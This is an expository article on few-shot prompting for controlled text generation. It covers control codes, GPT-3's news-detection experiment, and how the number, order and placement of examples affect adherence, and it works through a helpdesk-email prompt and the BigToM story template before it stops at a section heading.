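# Few-shot prompting for controlled text generation, and how closely the output follows the prompt

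## Few-shot prompting and what it can control

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to do a task by showing it finished examples. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contains several worked examples, usually an input followed by the wanted output, and then a new input for which the model supplies the output. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. People use the method for translation, classification and question answering. They also use it to produce text that must meet set requirements, such as product descriptions that share one layout, exam questions at a given difficulty, or short stories in which one character must know something that another does not. This kind of writing to requirements is a form of controllable text generation, which *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2022)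 defines as generating text according to a given "controlled element". The element may be a sentiment, a topic, a set of keywords, a format or an order of events.

### How a model continues a prompt

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the probability of a whole text $x$ as the product of these single steps:

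$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is the text already present when generation begins. Instructions, examples and stray line breaks therefore all affect the output in the same way, by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

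Programmers call the picking step sampling, and they usually adjust it with a temperature $T$. If the model gives token $i$ the score $s_i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

A temperature near zero makes the top-scoring token almost certain to be chosen, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Keskar and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model assigns most of the probability to Canberra but some to Sydney and Melbourne, so a sampled answer will occasionally be wrong even though the model's top choice is right. Likewise, a prompt that gives the right layout a 95% chance still produces a wrong one about one time in twenty. Researchers therefore measure adherence, the share of outputs that have the structure the prompt specifies, rather than judging a prompt by one good result.

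Sampling randomness affects the subject of the output as well as its layout. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to mark errors in news paragraphs written by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. More random sampling produced less repetition but more "off-prompt" text, which is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it.

### Control codes

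Before GPT-3, one way to control a model's output was to train it to respond to labels. Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model, on text that began with a control code such as Wikipedia, Reviews, Horror or Legal, and the user chose a code when generating text. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a story with a scream and a spider under the Horror code, and a satisfied buyer's review of a kitchen tool under Reviews. Adding a rating after the Reviews code constrained the text further. Grover, a news generator that Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues described in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), worked more like a template. It was trained on articles split into five named fields (domain, date, authors, headline and body), so a user could fill in some of them and have the model write the rest.

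Such codes limit the user to what the training data contained. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) makes this criticism and adds that building the dataset and training from scratch take a lot of effort. In a comparison in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), CTRL's codes, of which there were around 50, matched five of the seven topics but not military matters or space. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace the approach from 2017 to several projects of 2025 and 2026 that again attach labels to training text. Few-shot prompting requires no training, so it suits a writer who wants a new layout right away and cannot retrain a model to get it.

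### Zero, one and few examples

The usual definitions of zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompting come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only an instruction in plain language. One-shot adds a single example. Few-shot gives the model $K$ examples, each a context with its completion (such as an English sentence and its French translation), followed by a final context for the model to complete. Brown et al. typically set $K$ between 10 and 100, because that many examples fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 can process at once. The model's weights stay fixed in all three settings, unlike in fine-tuning, which trains the model further, typically on thousands of examples or more. Brown et al. use "in-context learning" for the model's adaptation to a task from its prompt alone, though *Prompt Programming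 for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argues that examples mostly point the model to a task it has already learned.

### The news-article experiment

Earlier researchers had tested GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by having it continue a plausible first sentence of a news story. This worked less well with GPT-3, which had a smaller share of news in its training text and often continued the sentence as if it were a tweet, adding invented replies or follow-up tweets. A single sentence can fit either kind of text. Reynolds and McDonell advise that a prompt should be consistent with the continuation its writer wants and inconsistent with the others. Brown and colleagues put three earlier news articles into the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of a proposed new one, and GPT-3 then reliably wrote short articles in the news genre.

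They then tested whether readers could tell these articles from real ones. They took 25 titles and subtitles from early 2020 from the website newser.com, all from articles outside the training data. The real articles averaged 215 words and the generated ones 200. Their text mentions four models, but the results cover eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), all with the same articles in the prompt. Each model wrote five versions per title, and a program kept the one closest in length to the real article. They also made a deliberately bad control using a model of 160 million parameters, with no articles in its prompt and more random sampling.

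Around 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each model. Each quiz had 25 articles, about half of them real. It came in two versions, and a title that appeared with its real article in one version appeared with the generated article in the other. Participants rated each article on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know", so guessing scores 50%.

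| Model that wrote the articles | Readers' mean accuracy | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Control (160 million) | 86% | 3.6% |
| 125 million | 76% | 4.9% |
| 350 million | 61% | 6.0% |
| 760 million | 68% | 8.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 7.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 7.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 6.2% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 7.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the largest model runs from 49% to 54%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. In a smaller test with longer texts, Brown and colleagues took 12 Reuters articles averaging 569 words, put one other Reuters article in the prompt, and got articles averaging 498 words from the 175-billion-parameter model. Readers' accuracy was 88% on the control and again 52% on GPT-3.

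The three articles controlled genre, but the evidence for this is only an observation, as Brown and colleagues do not report how often GPT-3 produced tweets with or without the articles. The reader test does not fill this gap, because no group read articles that the largest model had written from a title alone. The control differed from that model in size, prompt and randomness, so the drop from 86% to 52% does not measure the effect of the examples. The eight sizes did share a prompt, so the fall from 76% to 52% across them is good evidence about the effect of size. The close match in length is partly due to the program that picked one version out of five.

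Nobody asked the readers whether an article matched its title. The article that fooled the most people, with only 12% accuracy, was titled "United Methodists Agree to Historic Split", and its subtitle said that opponents of gay marriage would leave and form their own denomination. In GPT-3's article, the church's conference votes to tighten its ban on gay clergy, and those who opposed the vote plan to leave. The article reads like news but gets the event backwards. GPT-3 made a similar mistake on a grammar-correction task in the same paper. It kept to the pattern of a poor sentence followed by a good one, but when correcting a line about renting a house "cheap", it dropped the word "cheap", which lost part of the meaning.

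A year earlier, Zellers and colleagues had asked readers to rate, on a three-point scale, how well the body of an article agreed with its headline, date and author. Propaganda articles by Grover scored 2.64, against 2.85 for the human-written originals. The gap is small, but asking readers who wrote the text would not have revealed it. To look for such faults in GPT-3's text, Dou and colleagues had ten workers check each paragraph, because any one worker missed many errors. GPT-3 produced at least as much off-prompt text as models with 1.5 billion parameters, and more than human journalists did. The prompts were single sentences with no examples, so the result describes GPT-3 without few-shot prompting.

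Readers have not become much better at spotting machine text since. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found no reliable difference in how 1,054 participants rated human and machine news, though about 98% of the items were machine-written and the newest model was GPT-4o. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%, and other work in which people who write with language models every day did well. This matters less for controlled generation than it may seem, because a text can pass as human even if it follows only half of its prompt.

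### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The GPT-3 in that experiment was a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text. Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this to GPT-3. They first trained it on answers that people had written, then trained a second model to predict which of several answers people prefer, and finally tuned the first model to score well with the second. Human judges preferred the result to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time, so the examples closed some of the gap but not most of it. The tuned model also followed explicit constraints more reliably.

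An instruction-tuned model seldom needs examples to recognize a request for a news article. Examples still matter when the prompt has to supply something the model cannot know, and *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in the user's own style. The paper calls the ability to use such information in-context steerability and reports that instruction tuning often harms it. It compares base and tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, but on ordinary tests of knowledge and skill it helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2.

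In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism. The longer they trained the models, the less often the models could answer from the other side, even when the prompt described that side and told them to follow it. Their prompts used descriptions, not examples, and they pushed training in one direction much harder than a commercial developer would. Still, the result suggests that prompts may be least effective at eliciting values that a model's developers trained it away from.

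### Four levels of structure

Suppose, as an invented case, that a company wants a few hundred made-up customer emails to test its helpdesk software. It writes a template, a fixed layout that every record should share, with four slots, or named places for new content: Product, Problem, Tone and Email. The prompt holds several finished records like this one:

```
Product: electric kettle
Problem: the lid no longer shuts
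Tone: polite
Email: Hello, I bought a kettle from you in March, and the lid has stopped closing. Could you tell me how to get it repaired?
```

A new record follows the examples. Its product is a desk lamp, its problem is a cracked base, its tone is angry, and the "Email:" field is blank.

The output can succeed or fail at four levels. The first is format, which requires the four labels in the given order, each on its own line, with nothing added. The second is whether every slot is filled, since a record can keep the layout and leave one line blank. The third is the content of each slot taken alone. Product should name a product, and Tone should hold one of the tones on the company's list. The fourth is the relations between slots. The email has to be about the lamp, complain about the cracked base and sound angry. The Methodist article failed only at the fourth level. Its title, subtitle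 and body were all present and each would pass alone, but the body contradicted the subtitle.

When the company sets Product, Problem and Tone itself, they become variables, properties of the text that the prompt fixes at chosen values. It may then want to know more than how often the emails comply. Researchers use controllability for the stricter question of whether a way of prompting can bring the output to any value in the wanted range, whatever the starting prompt. Four kinds of failure would look like this in the company's emails:

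- Format error: the model adds a fifth line, "Reply:", for which the template has no place.
- Leakage, where content from the prompt turns up in output where it does not belong: the customer with the lamp complains about a lid that will not shut.
- Spillover, where a change in one variable causes an unrequested change in another: the company switches Tone from angry to polite, and the cracked base becomes a small scratch.
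- Drift, where adherence falls as the output or the session gets longer: the first fifty angry emails sound angry, and by the two-hundredth most are polite whatever the Tone line holds.

Of these, only the format error would stop a program that reads the records line by line. Emails with the other three faults would go into the test set, and the company would discover the faults later, if at all.

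## Choosing and arranging the examples

Let $I$ be the instruction in a few-shot prompt, $x$ the new input, which researchers call the query, and $E$ the list of $k$ examples,

$$E = \big((x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots, (x_k, y_k)\big)$$

in which $y_i$ is the wanted output for the input $x_i$. The model then draws its output $y$ from

$$p(y \mid I, E, x)$$

For the company's helpdesk emails, $x$ is the Product, Problem and Tone of the new record, and $y$ is the email. Each added example increases the prompt's length, and therefore its cost, by about the same amount.

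The writer can change how many pairs the list holds, which ones, their order, their place in the prompt and the marks that separate them. All of these choices shift the probabilities. Most researchers who have measured these shifts used classification tasks, where the output is one label from a short list, because a program can easily score a label. An email has no single right answer, so some of their results apply to emails better than others.

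### What the examples pass on

Examples are most reliable for showing the model what format to use. Piao, Liao and colleagues (*When Demonstrations Fail*, 2026) tested six models that accept sound and text on tasks such as transcribing speech and naming a speaker's emotion. Each prompt also required a format, such as answering in capitals, answering in JSON (a notation that programs can read) or writing out the reasoning. The table gives format compliance, the share of answers in the required format. For the last column, Piao and colleagues deleted the written format rule, so the model could learn the format only from the example.

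| Model | Rule, no example | Rule and one example | One example, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1% | 98.6% | 85.1% |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8% | 98.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8% | 91.1% | 58.5% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5% | 98.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 91.9% | 99.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 98.7% | 99.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1% | 55.7% | 22.6% |

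One example brought two of the weaker models close to 100% but did not make them better at the tasks themselves. Scores for transcription and emotion recognition stayed roughly flat from one example to eight, even when the examples included reasoning written by a stronger model.

Examples also indicate which answers are allowed. When Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels in 2022, so that a glowing review could be labeled "negative", accuracy on several classification tasks barely fell. This suggested that the models used the examples' format and list of labels but made little use of which label went with which input.

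*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found a limit to that result. Liu gave six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight short descriptions with labels, such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog", and then a new description of a dog. When the examples had a balanced mix of "dog" and "cat" labels, the models rated "dog" more probable than "cat" in 51% to 86% of cases. When all eight labels were "cat", they did so in 12% of cases for one model and 0% or 1% for the other five. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, had 42% accuracy when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were.

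Liu then replaced the labels with nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb). Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers, but this is too strong for real words. When Liu left "dog" out of the examples in a test with four animals, two of three models still answered "dog" correctly 44% and 46% of the time, compared with 78% or more when the examples included it. The same test also qualifies the 2022 finding, since random labels lowered accuracy to between 45% and 73%.

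In another experiment, Liu changed the labels in a sentiment task from single words to "very positive" and "very negative". Without examples, the models almost never began an answer with "very". With examples, they gave it a probability of 0.74 to 0.98, whichever sentiment the examples favoured. When every example was labelled "very positive", the models mostly followed "very" with "positive", and likewise for "very negative". So a model can learn the layout from the examples and also copy an unwanted pattern in their content. If every example email in the company's prompt is polite, the model may learn the four-line layout but also tend to write polite emails, whatever tone the Tone line specifies.

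These were base models, and the effect in chat models is less clear. Identical labels lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy by only 18 points when Liu used its normal chat format, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern. Liu tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

Sometimes examples convey the task itself. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) start with a prompt in which sentences about bad experiences end in "bar" and sentences about good ones end in "foo". A base model labels a new sentence correctly, although it did not learn these meanings in training. Much stronger models also learn from examples in this way. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) labels the points of a graph with the names of fruit, and the model must name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1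 Terra, with reasoning switched off, passed 80% accuracy with 32 examples in the prompt.

Matching each example input with its correct answer matters more for open-ended output than for labels. Piao and colleagues shuffled their examples so that each sound clip came with the answer to another clip. Format compliance did not change, and emotion recognition, which has four possible answers, stayed about the same, but transcription became clearly worse. Examples cannot include every possible transcript, so a model has to use the link between sound and text. Emails are also open-ended, so each example email should match its own Product, Problem and Tone exactly.

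Examples can also change the content of a longer text. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), Qwen3-8B estimated patients' risk of dementia and explained its reasoning. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the share of explanations that mentioned cognitive test evidence from 70% to 99%. The share that mentioned neurological signs or delirium rose from 13% to 80%, and the share that included cautions about the patient's other illnesses rose from 1% to 40%. This is some of the more useful evidence for template writers because it concerns the content of free text, but it comes from one small model and one medical task.

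### How a model uses the examples

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. On this account the model has learned from its training text that many kinds of task exist, and it uses the examples to work out which one it is looking at. If $h$ stands for a hypothesis about the task, then

$$p(y \mid E, x) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid E), \qquad p(h \mid E) \propto p(h) \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(x_i, y_i \mid h)$$

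The model starts with a prior probability $p(h)$ for each task, multiplies it by how well the task explains each example, and averages its predictions over the tasks that remain plausible.

In an invented example, a model assigns a 99% probability to the task "name the animal" and 1% to "always print cat", and assumes that 5% of labels in a naming task are wrong. The prompt contains two descriptions of dogs, both labelled "cat". Each one multiplies the odds in favour of naming by 0.05, so the odds fall from 99:1 to about 0.25:1, and "always print cat" now has a probability of about 80%. Identical labels therefore pose no problem for the Bayesian account, and Liu accepts this.

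Liu objects that a Bayesian learner should find five different nonsense labels uninformative, since they correspond to no sensible task, and go back to "dog". Liu also checked which answer each layer of Llama-3.2-1B favoured. When the prompt contained misleading labels, the middle layers favoured the correct answer almost 100% of the time, but the upper layers then overrode it. According to Liu, no Bayesian calculation would work out the right answer and then discard it.

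Neither point settles the matter. A learner could well have "the answers are code words" among its hypotheses, and five code words in a row are strong evidence for it. Base models do learn such codes from Gao and Gao's foo and bar prompt. The account describes which answers the model gives and leaves open how the network computes them, so the override in the upper layers is a problem only if one expects each layer to perform one step of Bayes' rule. Liu's results still matter in practice, because they show that a base model may follow a strange set of labels even when it has already computed the ordinary answer.

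Gao and Gao describe the computation itself, in three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They worked with attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another, and tested each step by transplanting a head's activity from one prompt into an almost identical one. In a prompt whose lines have the form "sentence -> label", they found the following sequence:

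1. At each label, heads in the middle layers store the class of the sentence before it, for example "bad experience". The label's position now holds a key (the class) and a value (the label).
2. At the end of the prompt, the model works out the class of the new sentence. Heads in the upper layers compare it with the stored keys and copy the labels whose keys match.
3. An early signal that some label has appeared twice opens this lookup. In prompts where each label occurred only once, Qwen3-4B answered with a label 10% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B, whose gate is weaker, 67%.
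4. Other heads work against the label that appeared last. When Gao and Gao disabled them, the model leaned toward the most recent label.

In a test of the first step, exchanging the two labels throughout a prompt reversed the answer, mainly through the values. Replacing a sentence with one from the other class affected the answer through the keys. Replacing it with another sentence from the same class had almost no effect, so the lookup used the sentence's class, not its wording.

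The ordinary meanings of labels compete with this lookup. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals "food" and sentences about food "animal", and in all three models the pull of the examples and the pull of the words' ordinary meanings nearly cancelled out. Within the Qwen3 family, the pull of meaning was about as strong as that of the examples at 0.6 billion parameters, but only about three quarters as strong at 8 billion. Instruction tuning strengthened both pulls about 2.5 times and left their balance almost unchanged. This suggests that a writer should give slots and their values names that mean what they normally mean, since examples that use "Tone: warm" for angry text have to overcome the usual meaning of "warm".

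Gao and Gao state that their account covers two-class labelling with at most twelve examples, not instructions or long texts. The lookup probably helps a model match a Tone line with earlier ones, but nobody has traced that for emails.

### How many examples

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, gave five models 200 news items to sort into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 examples. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of items given a label that deserve it) with recall $R$ (the share of items deserving a label that get it):

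$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The scores below are averages over the four categories, and 1 is perfect. The Llama 3.3 70B scores were computed with a corrected parser, the program that extracts the label from the model's answer.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
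| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

No single number of examples suits all five models. The small gains of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are not statistically significant with 200 items, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming them would take at least 700. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly with one example, which suggests that it could already tell the categories apart but needed an example of how to answer. With eight examples, its performance fell almost to its level without any. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed its capacity. This is hard to believe, because the model accepts 128,000 tokens and eight news items use a tiny part of that.

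Dwivedi and Soni propose that Llama 3.3 70B drops from 0.907 to 0.635 with two examples because a few examples lead it to reason about them when it should simply answer. They did not test this. Liu's results suggest another explanation. Prompts with three or fewer examples could not show all four allowed categories, and the score partly recovers at five examples, where every category can appear. Missing categories cannot fully explain the drop, since the instruction named all four and the score with eight examples is still well below the score with none. Dwivedi and Soni also built each prompt from a fixed set of examples sorted by category, so the table mixes the effect of the number of examples with the effects of the particular examples and their order.

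Adding many more examples can also make results worse. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models classify software requirements (statements of what a program must do) with up to 160 examples. On the larger of their datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start. On a harder task with twelve classes, Llama 3.2 3B began to assign several classes to one requirement, breaking the format the examples were meant to teach.

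More recent studies find small or uneven benefits in instruction-tuned models. *FewMMBench* (2026) tests models that take images and text. Instruction-tuned models gained little or nothing from examples, while some base models gained more than ten points. Eight examples were no better than four. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a test about physical fields, two examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on six tasks, lowered it on eight and left it unchanged on four. Its average score fell from 24.7 to 23.0.

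In all these cases, the model mostly needs the right answer, and examples are poor at supplying that. They are better at showing a layout, which one example is often enough to establish. The reason to add more examples to an email prompt is to show variety, and a handful is usually enough.

### Which examples

Correctly labelled examples can still make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 film reviews labelled positive or negative, then edited some to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say…", and its label changed from positive to negative. With all 32 edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama 2 7B. Replacing reviews with neutral facts such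 as "The sun rises in the east" reduced accuracy much less, so the harm did not come merely from disrupting the examples. Qiu and colleagues think the edited reviews made reversal look like part of the task.

Odd examples had almost no effect on the largest models of the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families. On a set of hard logic puzzles, Gemma 4 31B scored 85.9% with the original examples, 84.6% when distracting facts were added to them, and 87.3% with no examples. A writer who uses a large current model probably need not worry about a few odd examples, but one who uses a small model, perhaps to save money on thousands of emails, should make the examples look like the desired outputs.

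Examples that are too similar cause a different problem. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), 16 examples taught small models to answer with one lower-case word. In one experiment, all 16 came from the same question template, and accuracy on the other templates fell from 7.35% to 3.75%. The models had learned a shortcut that worked only for that template. Both figures are very low, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size, but the drop is consistent with Liu's result and suggests that a model may treat whatever all the examples share as a rule.

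When there are many examples to choose from, a program can pick the ones closest to each query. Tang and colleagues compared random choice, similarity of meaning (measured by a second model that turns sentences into lists of numbers) and TF-IDF, which scores texts as similar when they share words that are rare elsewhere. TF-IDF worked best for six of their seven models. *FewMMBench* found no clear advantage in choosing similar examples over random ones. In emails, close matches also give the model more material to copy. If the query is about a broken lamp, for instance, the model can copy more from an example about another broken lamp than from one about a kettle (see the section on leakage).

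### Order and place

The last example often has the most influence. In Liu's test, where the examples had identical wrong labels, correcting one example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last and made no difference when it came first. The attention heads Gao and Gao describe, which work against the latest label, reduce this bias but evidently don't remove it in every model.

Qiu and colleagues found a more mixed pattern when they edited a block of reviews at the start, in the middle or at the end of the list. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama 2 7B did worst when the edited reviews came at the end, with accuracy of 58.1%, against 72.9% when they were scattered at random. For the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the start was the worst position. With 24 edited reviews, its accuracy was 83.4% when they came first and 97.1% when they came last. A rule such as "put the best example last"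 therefore cannot hold for all models. Mixing the kinds of example is safer than grouping them, and Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which scattered labels did better than labels grouped by class.

The position of the whole block of examples can also affect performance. Chat models accept a system prompt, which holds general instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed the same five examples at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user's message. They tested ten open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks. On average, the start of the system prompt worked best and the end of the user's message, after the query, worked worst.

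Cobbina and Zhou's tests include two kinds of news summary, which makes them more relevant to generated text than most studies here. For Llama 3 3B, examples at the very start of the prompt improved 82.5% of the one-sentence summaries, while the same examples after the article improved 27.5%. For longer summaries, the figures were 49% and 1%. Position generally mattered less for large models, but Llama 3 70B did much better on arithmetic problems with the examples at the end. Cobbina and Zhou scored summaries by the words they share with a reference text, which is a rough measure of quality and doesn't show whether a summary keeps to a required format.

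### Delimiters and the instruction

Delimiters are the marks that separate the examples from each other and from the rest of the prompt. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends XML-style tags, which enclose text between named markers, and the same formatting in every example. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also recommends wrapping each example in tags so that the model can tell it from the instructions. Both are developers' recommendations, given without measurements. Liu compared several ways of joining an input to its label, including a colon, a question mark and an equals sign, and the fixation on identical labels persisted in all of them. Clear delimiters may therefore help a model tell where an example ends, but they will not make up for badly chosen examples.

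A written instruction helps even when the examples already show what it asks for. In Piao and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on complied 99.9% of the time with the instruction and 78.8% without it, averaged over one to eight examples. Adding examples made up only part of the loss. In several models, compliance was higher when the task description was deleted along with the instruction than when only the instruction was deleted, perhaps because the researchers had phrased the description differently in each example and the variation distracted the models.

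*STaR-DRO* (2026) gives similar evidence for extraction, where a model must label a text and quote the exact passage supporting each label. With one example in the prompt, a more carefully written instruction still added 17 points to the F1 score for quoted passages and about 5 points to the label scores. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, the longer instruction hurt when the prompt had no examples and helped when it had two. The examples seem to have shown the model how to apply the instruction. Google Cloud's guide recommends always including clear instructions with examples, because a model may otherwise pick up unintended patterns, and these results support that advice.

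### Reasoning models and the developers' advice

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some developers advise using fewer examples with them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI recommended starting with no examples for its o-series reasoning models and adding them only as needed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, shorter prompts that describe the wanted result usually work better than long lists of steps. Anthropic makes no exception for reasoning models and calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It recommends three to five that resemble the real use and vary enough to cover unusual cases. Google Cloud gives no number but warns that too many examples may cause the model to overfit, meaning it follows them too closely.

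The advice from OpenAI and Anthropic conflicts less than it seems to, because an example can show a model how to do a task or specify what the output should look like. A reasoning model has less need to be shown how to do the task, but it still cannot guess a company's house style, and reasoning does not seem to help much in inferring a format from examples. In Piao and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied slightly less often with reasoning on than with it off when the prompt did not state the format rule. The gap is small and the model dates from 2025, so the result only suggests that a writer should state the format in words with either kind of model.

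### The email prompt, rewritten

The examples in the company's first version could easily all have been polite. The new version below states the layout and the two allowed tones in words and puts the examples in tags. The four examples alternate between the two tones. The emails vary in length and opening words so that the model doesn't treat "Hello, I bought…" as part of the template. The prompt also begins the desired layout for the model to continue, a tip from Google's *Prompt design strategies*.

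```
Write the email for the new record at the end. We will use it
to test helpdesk software, so it should read like a message
from a real customer.
- Complain about the given Product and Problem only.
- Tone is either polite or angry. Follow the Tone line.
- Reply with the text of the email on one line. Add no label
  and nothing after it.
```

<examples>
<example>
Product: electric kettle
Problem: the lid no longer shuts
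Tone: polite
Email: Hello, I bought a kettle from you in March, and the lid has stopped closing. Could you tell me how to get it repaired?
</example>
<example>
Product: running shoes
Problem: two left shoes in the box
Tone: angry
Email: Two left shoes. Did nobody look in the box? Send me the right one or give me my money back.
</example>
<example>
Product: wall clock
Problem: it gains ten minutes a day
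Tone: polite
Email: My new wall clock runs about ten minutes fast every day, even with a fresh battery. I'd be grateful for a replacement if you have one in stock.
</example>
<example>
Product: garden hose
Problem: it leaks at the tap
Tone: angry
Email: I have now spent two evenings standing in a puddle because your hose leaks at the tap. Who do I have to shout at to get this fixed?
</example>
</examples>

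Product: desk lamp
Problem: the base is cracked
Tone: angry
Email:
```

The instruction and examples can go in the system prompt and the new record in the user's message, the placement that did best on average in Cobbina and Zhou's tests. The program that sends the prompt should also shuffle the four examples for each email, because otherwise an angry customer with a leaking hose always comes last. None of the experiments above used a prompt like this one, so the company should test it on the model it plans to use, with and without the examples, and compare a few dozen emails from each version before it generates several hundred.

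## Filling a template of named variables

In the company's email prompt, the model writes one slot and the company supplies the other three. Researchers who generate test questions often have the model write every slot. They need the slots to fit together exactly, because the fit determines which answer is correct, and several have published checks of how often the slots fit.

### BigToM's template

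In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write the material for BigToM, a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. In the best-known test of this kind, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Anyone who understands that Sally now has a false belief will expect her to look in the basket. Existing sets of these stories were small, and models may have seen them in training, so the researchers wanted a large new set with control conditions.

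The process began with a causal template, a list of variables and the causal links between them. In the template, an agent in some context has a desire and perceives an object in a certain state, which leads to a belief. An event then changes the object's state. Whether the agent notices the event determines what the agent believes afterwards. Belief and desire together lead to an action.

The prompt listed these variables as numbered slots, each with a short description, and asked for varied stories with uncommon names. It included three finished examples. GPT-4, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, had to write exactly one sentence per slot. The table shows the main slots and a shortened version of what GPT-4 wrote for a story about a diver named Mei.

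| Slot | What the prompt asks for | GPT-4's sentence, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Context | An agent in a specific situation | Mei dives for pearls off a Japanese village. |
| Desire | The agent's goal | She wants a pearl for her grandmother's birthday. |
| Percept | The agent perceives an object's state; no mention of belief | She spots an oyster that looks likely to hold a pearl. |
| Belief | The agent believes the object is in that state | She believes there is a pearl in it. |
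| Event | Something changes the state; no mention of the agent | An octopus opens the oyster, which is empty. |
| Awareness | Two versions: the agent perceives the event, or does not | She notices the octopus. / She does not notice it. |
| Action | Two versions: one for the new state, one for the old | She looks for another oyster. / She dives for this one. |

GPT-4 also wrote questions about Mei's belief, desire and action, and answered each question for both versions of her awareness. It added a random event, a school of fish swimming past, which doesn't change the oyster and which Mei either sees or doesn't see. A filled template contains 21 sentences.

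The two "no mention" rules let a program recombine the sentences. If the event slot included Mei watching the octopus open the oyster, the sentence in which she does not notice it would contradict the story.

### From slots to 5,000 items

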